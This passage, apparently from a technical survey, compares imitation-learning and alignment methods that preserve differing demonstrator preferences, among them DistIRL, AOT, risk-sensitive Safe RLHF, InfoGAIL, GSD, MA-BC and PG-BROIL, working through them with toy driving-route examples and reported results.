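When each trajectory has one score, the integral equals the average amount by which the learner is ahead when both lists of scores are sorted and compared position by position. If only time counts, the demonstrations take 2 and 8 units and the (5, 5) route always takes 5. The averages are equal, so a method that compares averages detects no difference. In the sorted lists, the learner is worse by 3 at one position and better by 3 at the other, which gives a violation of 1.5.

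The reward player can remove that violation by switching to equal weights, which make every trip cost 5. If the town's only routes are (2, 8), (8, 2) and (5, 5), no policy can then create a new violation. If we ignore the two extra terms, the game could end there with the learner always taking the same route, whichever of the three it is. DistIRL needs one reward that explains the demonstrations, whereas a guarantee for a range of rewards has to hold under the least favourable one.

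A method can also learn a distribution of rewards without learning that people differ. Suppose a random half of all trips receives the hurried weights (0.9 and 0.1) and the other half the cautious ones, regardless of who is driving. The cost of a fast trip is then 2.6 or 7.4 with equal probability, and so is the cost of a slow trip. An imitator that always drives fast therefore has the same return distribution as the two groups together. DistIRL draws the reward for each situation and action independently, which is even further from describing a person with stable preferences.

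The policy player's exact objective is intractable, so DistIRL replaces it with a *distortion risk measure*, a weighted average of the return at every percentile. The main experiments use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5 percent, the average of the worst twentieth of returns. One return distribution dominates another exactly when it is at least as good under every distortion risk measure, so a single measure doesn't establish dominance. Optimizing a single measure also doesn't preserve variety in behavior. If each route has a fixed return, the best policy under any such measure is to take the route with the highest return every time, and only the randomness term counteracts this.

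Training alternates between estimating the learner's return distribution, improving the policy and updating the reward. Wu and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, the average squared gradient of the reward objective is of order $K^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold smaller value takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The proof assumes exact policy updates and a fixed risk measure. It shows that training approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective. That point may not be the best solution, and the learned reward may not be the demonstrator's true reward.

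The main experiment used three simulated robots that occasionally received large penalties. The half-cheetah, for example, had a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points at each step where it ran too fast. For each robot, the demonstrations were ten recordings of a trained, risk-averse agent. The table gives average returns over five training runs. ValueDICE is an earlier imitation method that also learns from fixed recordings.

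| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL comes close to the demonstrator on all three. In a separate half-cheetah test, replacing the dominance loss with a comparison of averages reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scored 0. This is fairly direct evidence that comparing whole distributions helps when the demonstrator avoids risk. But each robot had only one demonstrator with one attitude to risk, so the tests included no conflicting aims for the method to preserve.

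The method's other results are more about explaining behavior than imitating it. From 159 recordings of freely moving mice, it inferred rewards whose averages correlated at about 0.3 with measured dopamine levels. The correlation is modest, though training did not use the dopamine measurements.

### Sorting scores in language models

Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), the language-model method mentioned earlier, also compares one score per answer. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, train the model on answers that people have marked as chosen or rejected. The score comes from the model itself. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

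$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely.

In the unpaired version of AOT, the scores of chosen answers should dominate the scores of rejected answers, and the chosen and rejected answers may come from different prompts. In the paired version, each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, and the score is the log of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's. The new model's distribution of this score should dominate the reference model's.

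To measure violations, the program sorts $n$ scores that should be higher, $u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)}$, and $n$ that should be lower, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$, and computes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big).$$

Here $h$ is a convex penalty for falling short, such as $(\beta-z)_+^2$ with a margin $\beta$. Pairing the values in sorted order solves the transport problem exactly. If two pairs match the lower $u$ with the higher $v$, swapping partners keeps the sum of the two differences the same but moves them closer together. Because $h$ is convex, the total penalty can't increase. Repeating such swaps leads to the sorted order. The learning step holds the current order fixed while it computes the gradient.

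Suppose the chosen answers to three prompts score 3, 1 and −1, and the rejected answers to the same prompts score 2, −2 and 0. The rejected answer scores higher on the third prompt. But after each set of scores is sorted, the chosen score is 1 higher at every position, so the unpaired penalty with a margin of 1 is zero. Dominance across all prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer scores higher on each prompt.

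It doesn't protect disagreeing users either. Suppose half the raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other half prefer B. The chosen and rejected lists then contain the same answers in the same proportions, so the sorted differences are all zero and the penalty doesn't push the model toward either answer. With a 60–40 split, a fifth of the positions compare A with B, and training favours A until it leads by the margin. The margin may stop B from disappearing, but the objective doesn't require the model to keep it.

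AOT's best model was among the highest-scoring models with 7 billion parameters on a leaderboard for following instructions at the time. Melnyk and colleagues show that AOT also produced wider gaps between chosen and rejected scores across the percentiles than two rival training methods did. Neither measure shows whether the model served people with different preferences.

### Limiting harm relative to a reference model

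*Safe RLHF* trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (March 2026) builds on this with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces the limit on average harm with a comparison between the new model's distribution of harm scores and the reference model's. The aim is for the reference model's distribution to dominate the new model's, since higher scores mean more harm.

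The constraint in training is looser than that goal. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\theta(q)$ be the costs at percentile $q$ for the reference model and the new model. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

This constraint sets a minimum for the improvements without limiting the losses. Suppose the reference model's answers have a cost of 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the new model's have a cost of 0 or 8. The new model gains 4 at the lower position and loses 2 at the upper one. The integral of the gains is 2, so the constraint holds for $\kappa=2$ even though the new model's worst answers are more harmful. The paper acknowledges that a large value doesn't certify dominance, and suggests that losses typically shrink towards zero in training. Its main results report only gains minus losses, so they don't show that any model reached dominance.

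A designer can also weight the percentiles. If all the weight were on the worse half of answers, the improvement in the example would be 0 and the new model would fail. In general, weighted gains minus weighted losses equal the reduction in a *spectral risk measure*, such as CVaR, which is a weighted average of costs that puts more weight on worse outcomes.

The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 and averaged the results over three runs. The harm model rated 55 percent of the reference model's answers safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and between 88 and 97 percent for the seven versions of RAD. The version that weighted every percentile equally, the closest to plain first-order dominance, reached 92 percent. The version with the highest share of safe answers used CVaR over only the worst tenth of answers, but its answers had a higher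 average cost than Safe RLHF's and were less helpful.

On a separate set of harmful requests, another language model rated the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6 percent of cases and more harmful in 24.9 percent, with the rest tied. It rated the equally weighted version's answers less harmful in 38.0 percent and more harmful in 39.8 percent. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from emphasising the worst outcomes, and there is little sign that dominance helps without that emphasis.

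A single harm score can also hide which users are harmed. Suppose answer A offends one group of users, answer B offends another, and the harm model gives both answers a score of 3. If a model that gave each answer half the time starts always giving A, its distribution of harm scores stays the same, even though the first group now gets an offensive answer every time.

### Comparing distributions under many rewards

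Lazzati and Metelli also define a version for an unknown reward, which requires a match under the least favourable reward function:

$$\min_\pi\max_r W\big(\eta_r^\pi,\eta_r^D\big).$$

The class contains every function that gives each action, in each situation and at each step, a reward between 0 and 1. With this class, equal weights no longer conceal that an imitator has lost a behaviour. If the program knows how the world responds, then for $S$ situations and $A$ actions, a number of demonstrations proportional to $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. But the result assumes a solver for the optimisation problem, and Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether an efficient one exists.

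Even with such a solver, the imitator couldn't improve on the demonstrators, because reaching a distance of zero under every reward in this class would mean reproducing their distribution of whole trajectories exactly.

A one-sided comparison would allow the imitator to improve on the demonstrations. The program could draw many weightings, sort the imitator's and the demonstrations' costs under each, and average only the shortfalls. If the weight on time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, always taking the (4, 4) route has an average shortfall of 1/3, while the even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) has none. The mix of (2, 2) and (5, 5) would also pass, though it fails under PSD's single pairing, because this comparison would test dominance separately for each weighting.

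*Slicing* means breaking a transport problem into many one-dimensional ones. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) lists AOT as an application, although AOT has only one score to sort.

Because slicing averages over weightings, it can hide a large loss to a few people. Someone who cares only about time has a shortfall of 1 with the (4, 4) route, three times the average. With ten features and weightings drawn uniformly, only about one weighting in 2,000 puts more than two thirds of the weight on a single feature. To protect people with such preferences, the program would have to search for the worst weighting, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

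## What other methods keep distinct behaviours or allow for an uncertain reward?

Besides using stochastic dominance, a designer can stop an imitator from dropping behaviours by giving the policy an extra input that selects a behaviour, or by training a separate policy for each kind of demonstrator. Other methods start from the uncertainty about the reward and search for one policy that does acceptably under all the plausible reward functions.

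### A hidden code that selects the behaviour

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extends GAIL to unlabelled demonstrations from several people with different habits. At the start of each trip, the program draws a *latent code* $c$, such as 1 or 2, and keeps it fixed until the end. The policy chooses each action based on the situation and the code, so code 1 might come to produce fast driving and code 2 slow driving. The designer has to set the number of codes and their probabilities beforehand.

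Ordinary GAIL gives the policy no reason to use the code. InfoGAIL therefore adds a second network, $Q$, which tries to guess the code from the imitator's behaviour, and rewards the policy when the guess is good. The added term is

$$L=\mathbb E\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c),$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the codes, about 0.69 for two equally likely ones. If the policy ignores the code, the best guess is a half for each and $L$ is 0. If one code always drives fast and the other always slowly, the guess is certain and $L$ rises to 0.69. This term never exceeds the *mutual information* between code and trip, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) uses a very similar objective, also to prevent collapse to a single mode.

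In a first test, the unlabelled demonstrations showed a point moving around a plane in three kinds of circle. InfoGAIL reproduced each kind with a different code. GAIL, which had the same codes but no reward for using them, drew circular paths without separating the kinds, and behavioural cloning drifted away from the circles. Li and colleagues also report that InfoGAIL, trained on human driving in a racing simulator, used different codes to reproduce different driving styles with camera images as input.

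A fixed code acts as a memory, but it isn't guaranteed to stop the imitator from changing speed at the bridge. InfoGAIL's discriminator takes one situation and action at a time, and so does $Q$ in practice, because processing whole trips took too much computation. Suppose code 1 drives the first leg fast and the second slowly, and code 2 does the reverse. Each leg is fast half of the time, as in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can't tell the two apart. The leg and the speed together reveal the code, so $Q$ always identifies it correctly. Both parts of the objective are then at their best values, yet every trip has cost (5, 5), unlike any demonstration.

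### Variety that is relevant to the task

The mutual-information term also rewards any difference that $Q$ can detect, however useless. Sreeramdass and colleagues show this in a simple maze where the demonstrators reach a goal through different waypoints. When they weighted variety heavily, InfoGAIL's paths strayed arbitrarily from the demonstrations, and many bunched together.

Their own method, Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), learns a score $f$ between 0 and 1 for how relevant each combination of situation and action is to the task. Write $x$ and $x'$ for two successive combinations and $\mu(x)$ for the code that the guessing network assigns to $x$. GSD requires

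$$\lVert\mu(x)-\mu(x')\rVert\;\le\;\lambda_C\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\,f(x'),$$

and enforces this mainly where $f(x)$ is high. If $x'$ is irrelevant to the task, its code must stay close to that of $x$, so the policy earns little for wandering there. To learn $f$, GSD splits the discriminator's score into a part shared by all codes and a part specific to each code, and penalises the specific part. The shared part becomes $f$, which then covers the whole region over which demonstrators differ, including the gaps between them.

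GSD is meant to produce behaviours that nobody demonstrated, so its codes are continuous. The experimenters varied one quantity in each of three simulated tasks, divided its range into five intervals and recorded five demonstrations per training interval. In the harder test, the imitator was trained only on the second and fourth intervals and had to reach the first and fifth. The experimenters drew 50 codes and measured how close the nearest resulting behaviour came to the desired value.

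| Task and varied quantity | Gap from desired value to nearest demonstrated interval's centre | InfoGAIL's error | Best other variant's error | GSD's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running speed (m/s) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Overtaking, distance when changing lanes (m) | 7.4 | 3.94 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Robot arm, where it places an object (m) | 0.16 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

GSD closed most of the gap in overtaking and object placement, but only about half of it in running, where different speeds need different gaits. On average, it outperformed the next best method by about 25 percent in this test and 18 percent when the missing values lay between demonstrated ones.

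Every method was tuned on the values used for testing, so the absolute errors are probably too low. Taking the best of 50 codes also assumes that somebody knows which behaviour they want and can try out the candidates. There is less evidence from human demonstrations. An expert guided a robot arm through five push strokes and five lobs in table tennis, and in simulation GSD then returned the ball most reliably and with the widest variety of heights.

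### Diffusion policies

Many roboticists train a generative policy on the pooled recordings instead of using an explicit code. The policy turns random noise into an action. A *diffusion policy* does this in small steps that each remove some of the noise. The designer needs no labels, features or simulator.

Sreeramdass and colleagues compared GSD with a diffusion policy that used 24 refinement steps. In overtaking, the two came about equally close to desired values between the demonstrated ones, but GSD came closer outside that range. GSD also came closer on the half-cheetah and the robot arm. They attribute much of this to GSD interacting with the simulated world during training, while the diffusion policy learned only from a handful of recordings. They also excluded diffusion policies that use past situations or predict several actions at once, which could help at the bridge.

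### Splitting the data where demonstrators disagree

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues argue that pooling the demonstrations is the mistake. They assume that each demonstrator has a different objective and is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on average on every objective and better on one. Their counterexample closely resembles the two groups of drivers. One demonstrator always takes an action worth 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and another always takes an action worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A third action, which nobody demonstrated, is worth about 0.83 on both. Cloning the pooled data gives an even mix of the first two actions, which is worth 0.5 on each objective however much data there is.

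An exact copy of the two groups of drivers fails by this standard, because the (4, 4) route has better averages, though the copy succeeds under PSD. By both standards, always driving fast is a good imitation of the fast group, and always driving slowly is a good imitation of the slow group. The method of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore returns a separate policy for each demonstrator.

Training each policy only on its own demonstrator's recordings would work, but it wastes data, since fast and slow drivers park in the same way. Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC) shares the uncontroversial part:

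1. Find every situation in which two demonstrators took different actions.
2. Pool everybody's recordings from all the other situations.
3. For each demonstrator, train a policy by behavioural cloning on the pooled recordings plus that demonstrator's own.

A theorem about Pareto-optimal policies motivates the sharing. If two such policies are neighbours on the frontier, changing the action in one situation at a time can turn one into the other, and every policy along the way is also Pareto-optimal. Similar optimal policies are therefore common, although the theorem doesn't limit how often two particular demonstrators disagree.

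The gain in data is easy to calculate. Let $S_c$ be the number of situations in which all demonstrators agree and $S_d$ the number in which they don't. Let $N$ be the number of recorded actions, of which $N_\ell$ come from demonstrator $\ell$, and let $\gamma$ again be the discount factor. On average over possible datasets, policy $\ell$ falls short of its demonstrator on any objective by at most

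$$\frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{C_\ell\,S_c}{N}+\frac{S_d}{N_\ell}\right).$$

The factor $C_\ell$ is the largest ratio, across agreed situations, of how often demonstrator $\ell$ visits a situation to how often it appears in the pooled data. Suppose there are ten demonstrators with equal amounts of data and 1,000 situations, of which 50 are disputed. If they all visit the agreed situations equally often, $C_\ell$ is 1 and the bracket equals $1{,}450/N$. Separate training gives $10{,}000/N$, so MA-BC needs about a seventh of the data for the same bound. If some agreed situation occurs only in demonstrator $\ell$'s trips, $C_\ell$ rises to 10 and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that, for two demonstrators, no method that uses only recordings and returns a policy for each can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

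The basic algorithm requires each recording to be labelled with who made it. An extension recovers this information from the trips. It draws a graph with a node for each disputed combination of situation and action, and links two nodes when they occur in the same trip. At the bridge there are four nodes, for fast and slow driving on each leg. The fast drivers' trips link the two fast nodes and the slow drivers' trips link the two slow nodes, which separates the two groups. With enough data, the links are almost certain to appear. If there are 50 disputed situations and each sampled observation has a 1 percent chance of supplying any given link, the chance that the graph is incomplete after 1,000 observations is at most about 0.2 percent.

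But a single trip that is fast on one leg and slow on the other would join all four nodes into one group. The extension rules this out by assuming that each demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. With three or more demonstrators, it also assumes that no two act alike in any disputed situation. Few collections of human recordings would meet these conditions.

The experiments support the theory on small problems. In results averaged over 100 trials in three grid worlds, pooled cloning never reached the Pareto frontier, separate cloning reached it slowly, and MA-BC reached it with less data. One grid is a corridor leading to a fork, with gold on one side and a gem on the other. Each step in the corridor carries a 10 percent risk of death, so an imitator that wavers between the two at the fork usually dies before reaching either.

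Sharing demonstrations between demonstrators can cause errors when data are scarce. In a treasure-hunting grid with five trips per demonstrator, MA-BC copied some of the treasure seeker's moves into the policy of the demonstrator who wanted to save time, which led that policy away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trips each, most of these conflicts were visible in the recordings, and the error almost vanished.

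For a simulated drone, whose situations never repeat exactly, the program pooled recordings from nearby situations when the actions were similar enough. Generous pooling helped when there was little data but hurt when there was more. This version has no guarantee, and the experimenters set its threshold using the demonstrators' true controllers, which a real designer wouldn't know. All the demonstrators in these experiments were computer programs.

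### One hedged policy for many rewards

Javed and colleagues, whose Point Bot task the SDPO experiment later adapted, treat the reward as unknown but give each candidate a probability. Usually this is a *posterior*, the probabilities that remain plausible after seeing the demonstrations or people's preferences between them. Their method, PG-BROIL, maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_r\big[v(\pi,r)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v(\pi,r)\big],$$

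where $v(\pi,r)$ is the policy's expected return under reward function $r$. The CVaR term is an average over the least favourable candidates. With $\alpha=0.9$, it covers the worst tenth of the probability. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives a policy that is best on average across candidates, and lower values give a more cautious one.

In each round, the program runs the policy, scores the resulting trips under every candidate reward function, and gives the candidates in the worst tail extra weight in a policy gradient update. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.9$, a candidate in the tail counts 11 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The method needs more scoring than ordinary reinforcement learning but no more driving.

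*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced the objective and solved it by linear programming, which limited it to small tasks with known rules. In its experiments, the approach performed better overall than a method that considers only the worst reward and one that ignores risk. Javed and colleagues extended the approach to continuous control, and report that hedging outperformed leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

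Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to the hurried weights (0.9 on time, 0.1 on risk) and the cautious weights (0.1 on time, 0.9 on risk). The available routes have time and risk penalties of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4, 4).

| Policy | Expected return, hurried weights | Expected return, cautious weights | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
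| Always (2, 7) | −2.5 | −6.5 | −4.5 |

The compromise has the best average and the best worst case, so PG-BROIL chooses it for every $\lambda$, and neither of the two kinds of driving remains. This happens because $v$ averages over trips before the method compares rewards, so the even mix gets no credit for the half of its trips that a hurried customer would love. Javed and colleagues also allow a version that measures each return relative to the demonstrator's, but the demonstrations have an average cost of 5 under every weighting, so the choice stays the same.

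Changing $\lambda$ in PG-BROIL can produce several policies, but they don't necessarily match the demonstrators'. If the hurried weights have a probability of 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, PG-BROIL always drives fast when $\lambda$ is above about 0.69 and always takes the compromise below that, so no value of $\lambda$ produces slow driving.

PG-BROIL is designed for uncertainty about one person's reward, and a posterior fitted to pooled recordings may not preserve the disagreement between drivers. Suppose the program uses the model of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with one reward for all the drivers. If the town's routes cost (2, 8), (8, 2) and (4, 4), the weights that best explain an even mix of fast and slow trips are 0.5 and 0.5. More recordings narrow the posterior around these average weights, which neither group has.

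### How the families compare

The guarantees in the last column assume that training succeeds.

| Family | Needs to know who made each recording? | Must the designer choose features? | Can the imitator improve on the demonstrations? | Guarantee for each reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent codes (InfoGAIL, GSD) | No, but the designer sets the form of the code | No | Not by imitation alone | None for an individual code |
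| Diffusion policies | No | No | Not by design | Same average return as the pooled demonstrations, if the copy is exact |
| MA-BC | Yes, or strong assumptions to infer it | No | Not by design | Each policy's average return is close to its own demonstrator's |
| PG-BROIL | No | Yes, or a learned reward model | Yes | None for a single reward, only for a weighted combination |
| PSD | No | Yes | Yes | The whole distribution of returns is at least as good as the pooled demonstrations' |

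The two methods that can improve on the demonstrations both need some measure of "better", given as features or as candidate rewards. InfoGAIL can also improve on them if the designer specifies part of the reward. When Li and colleagues added a hand-written penalty for collisions and leaving the road, their simulated car drove considerably further on average.

Labels let a user choose which behaviour an imitator follows. For example, a customer in a hurry can choose MA-BC's fast policy. InfoGAIL offers a similar choice, but someone first has to run its policy with each code to see which behaviour the code produces.

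Labels could also help PSD, because a designer who knows which recordings came from the fast group can run PSD on that group alone. Every trip must then score at most 2 for time and 8 for risk, which rules out the (4, 4) route and allows (2, 7). The slow group gets its own policy the same way, and the policy each customer chooses has a dominance guarantee relative to the drivers that customer resembles. However, each policy would have fewer demonstrations to learn from, and a slow trip mislabelled as fast would allow the fast policy to drive slowly again.
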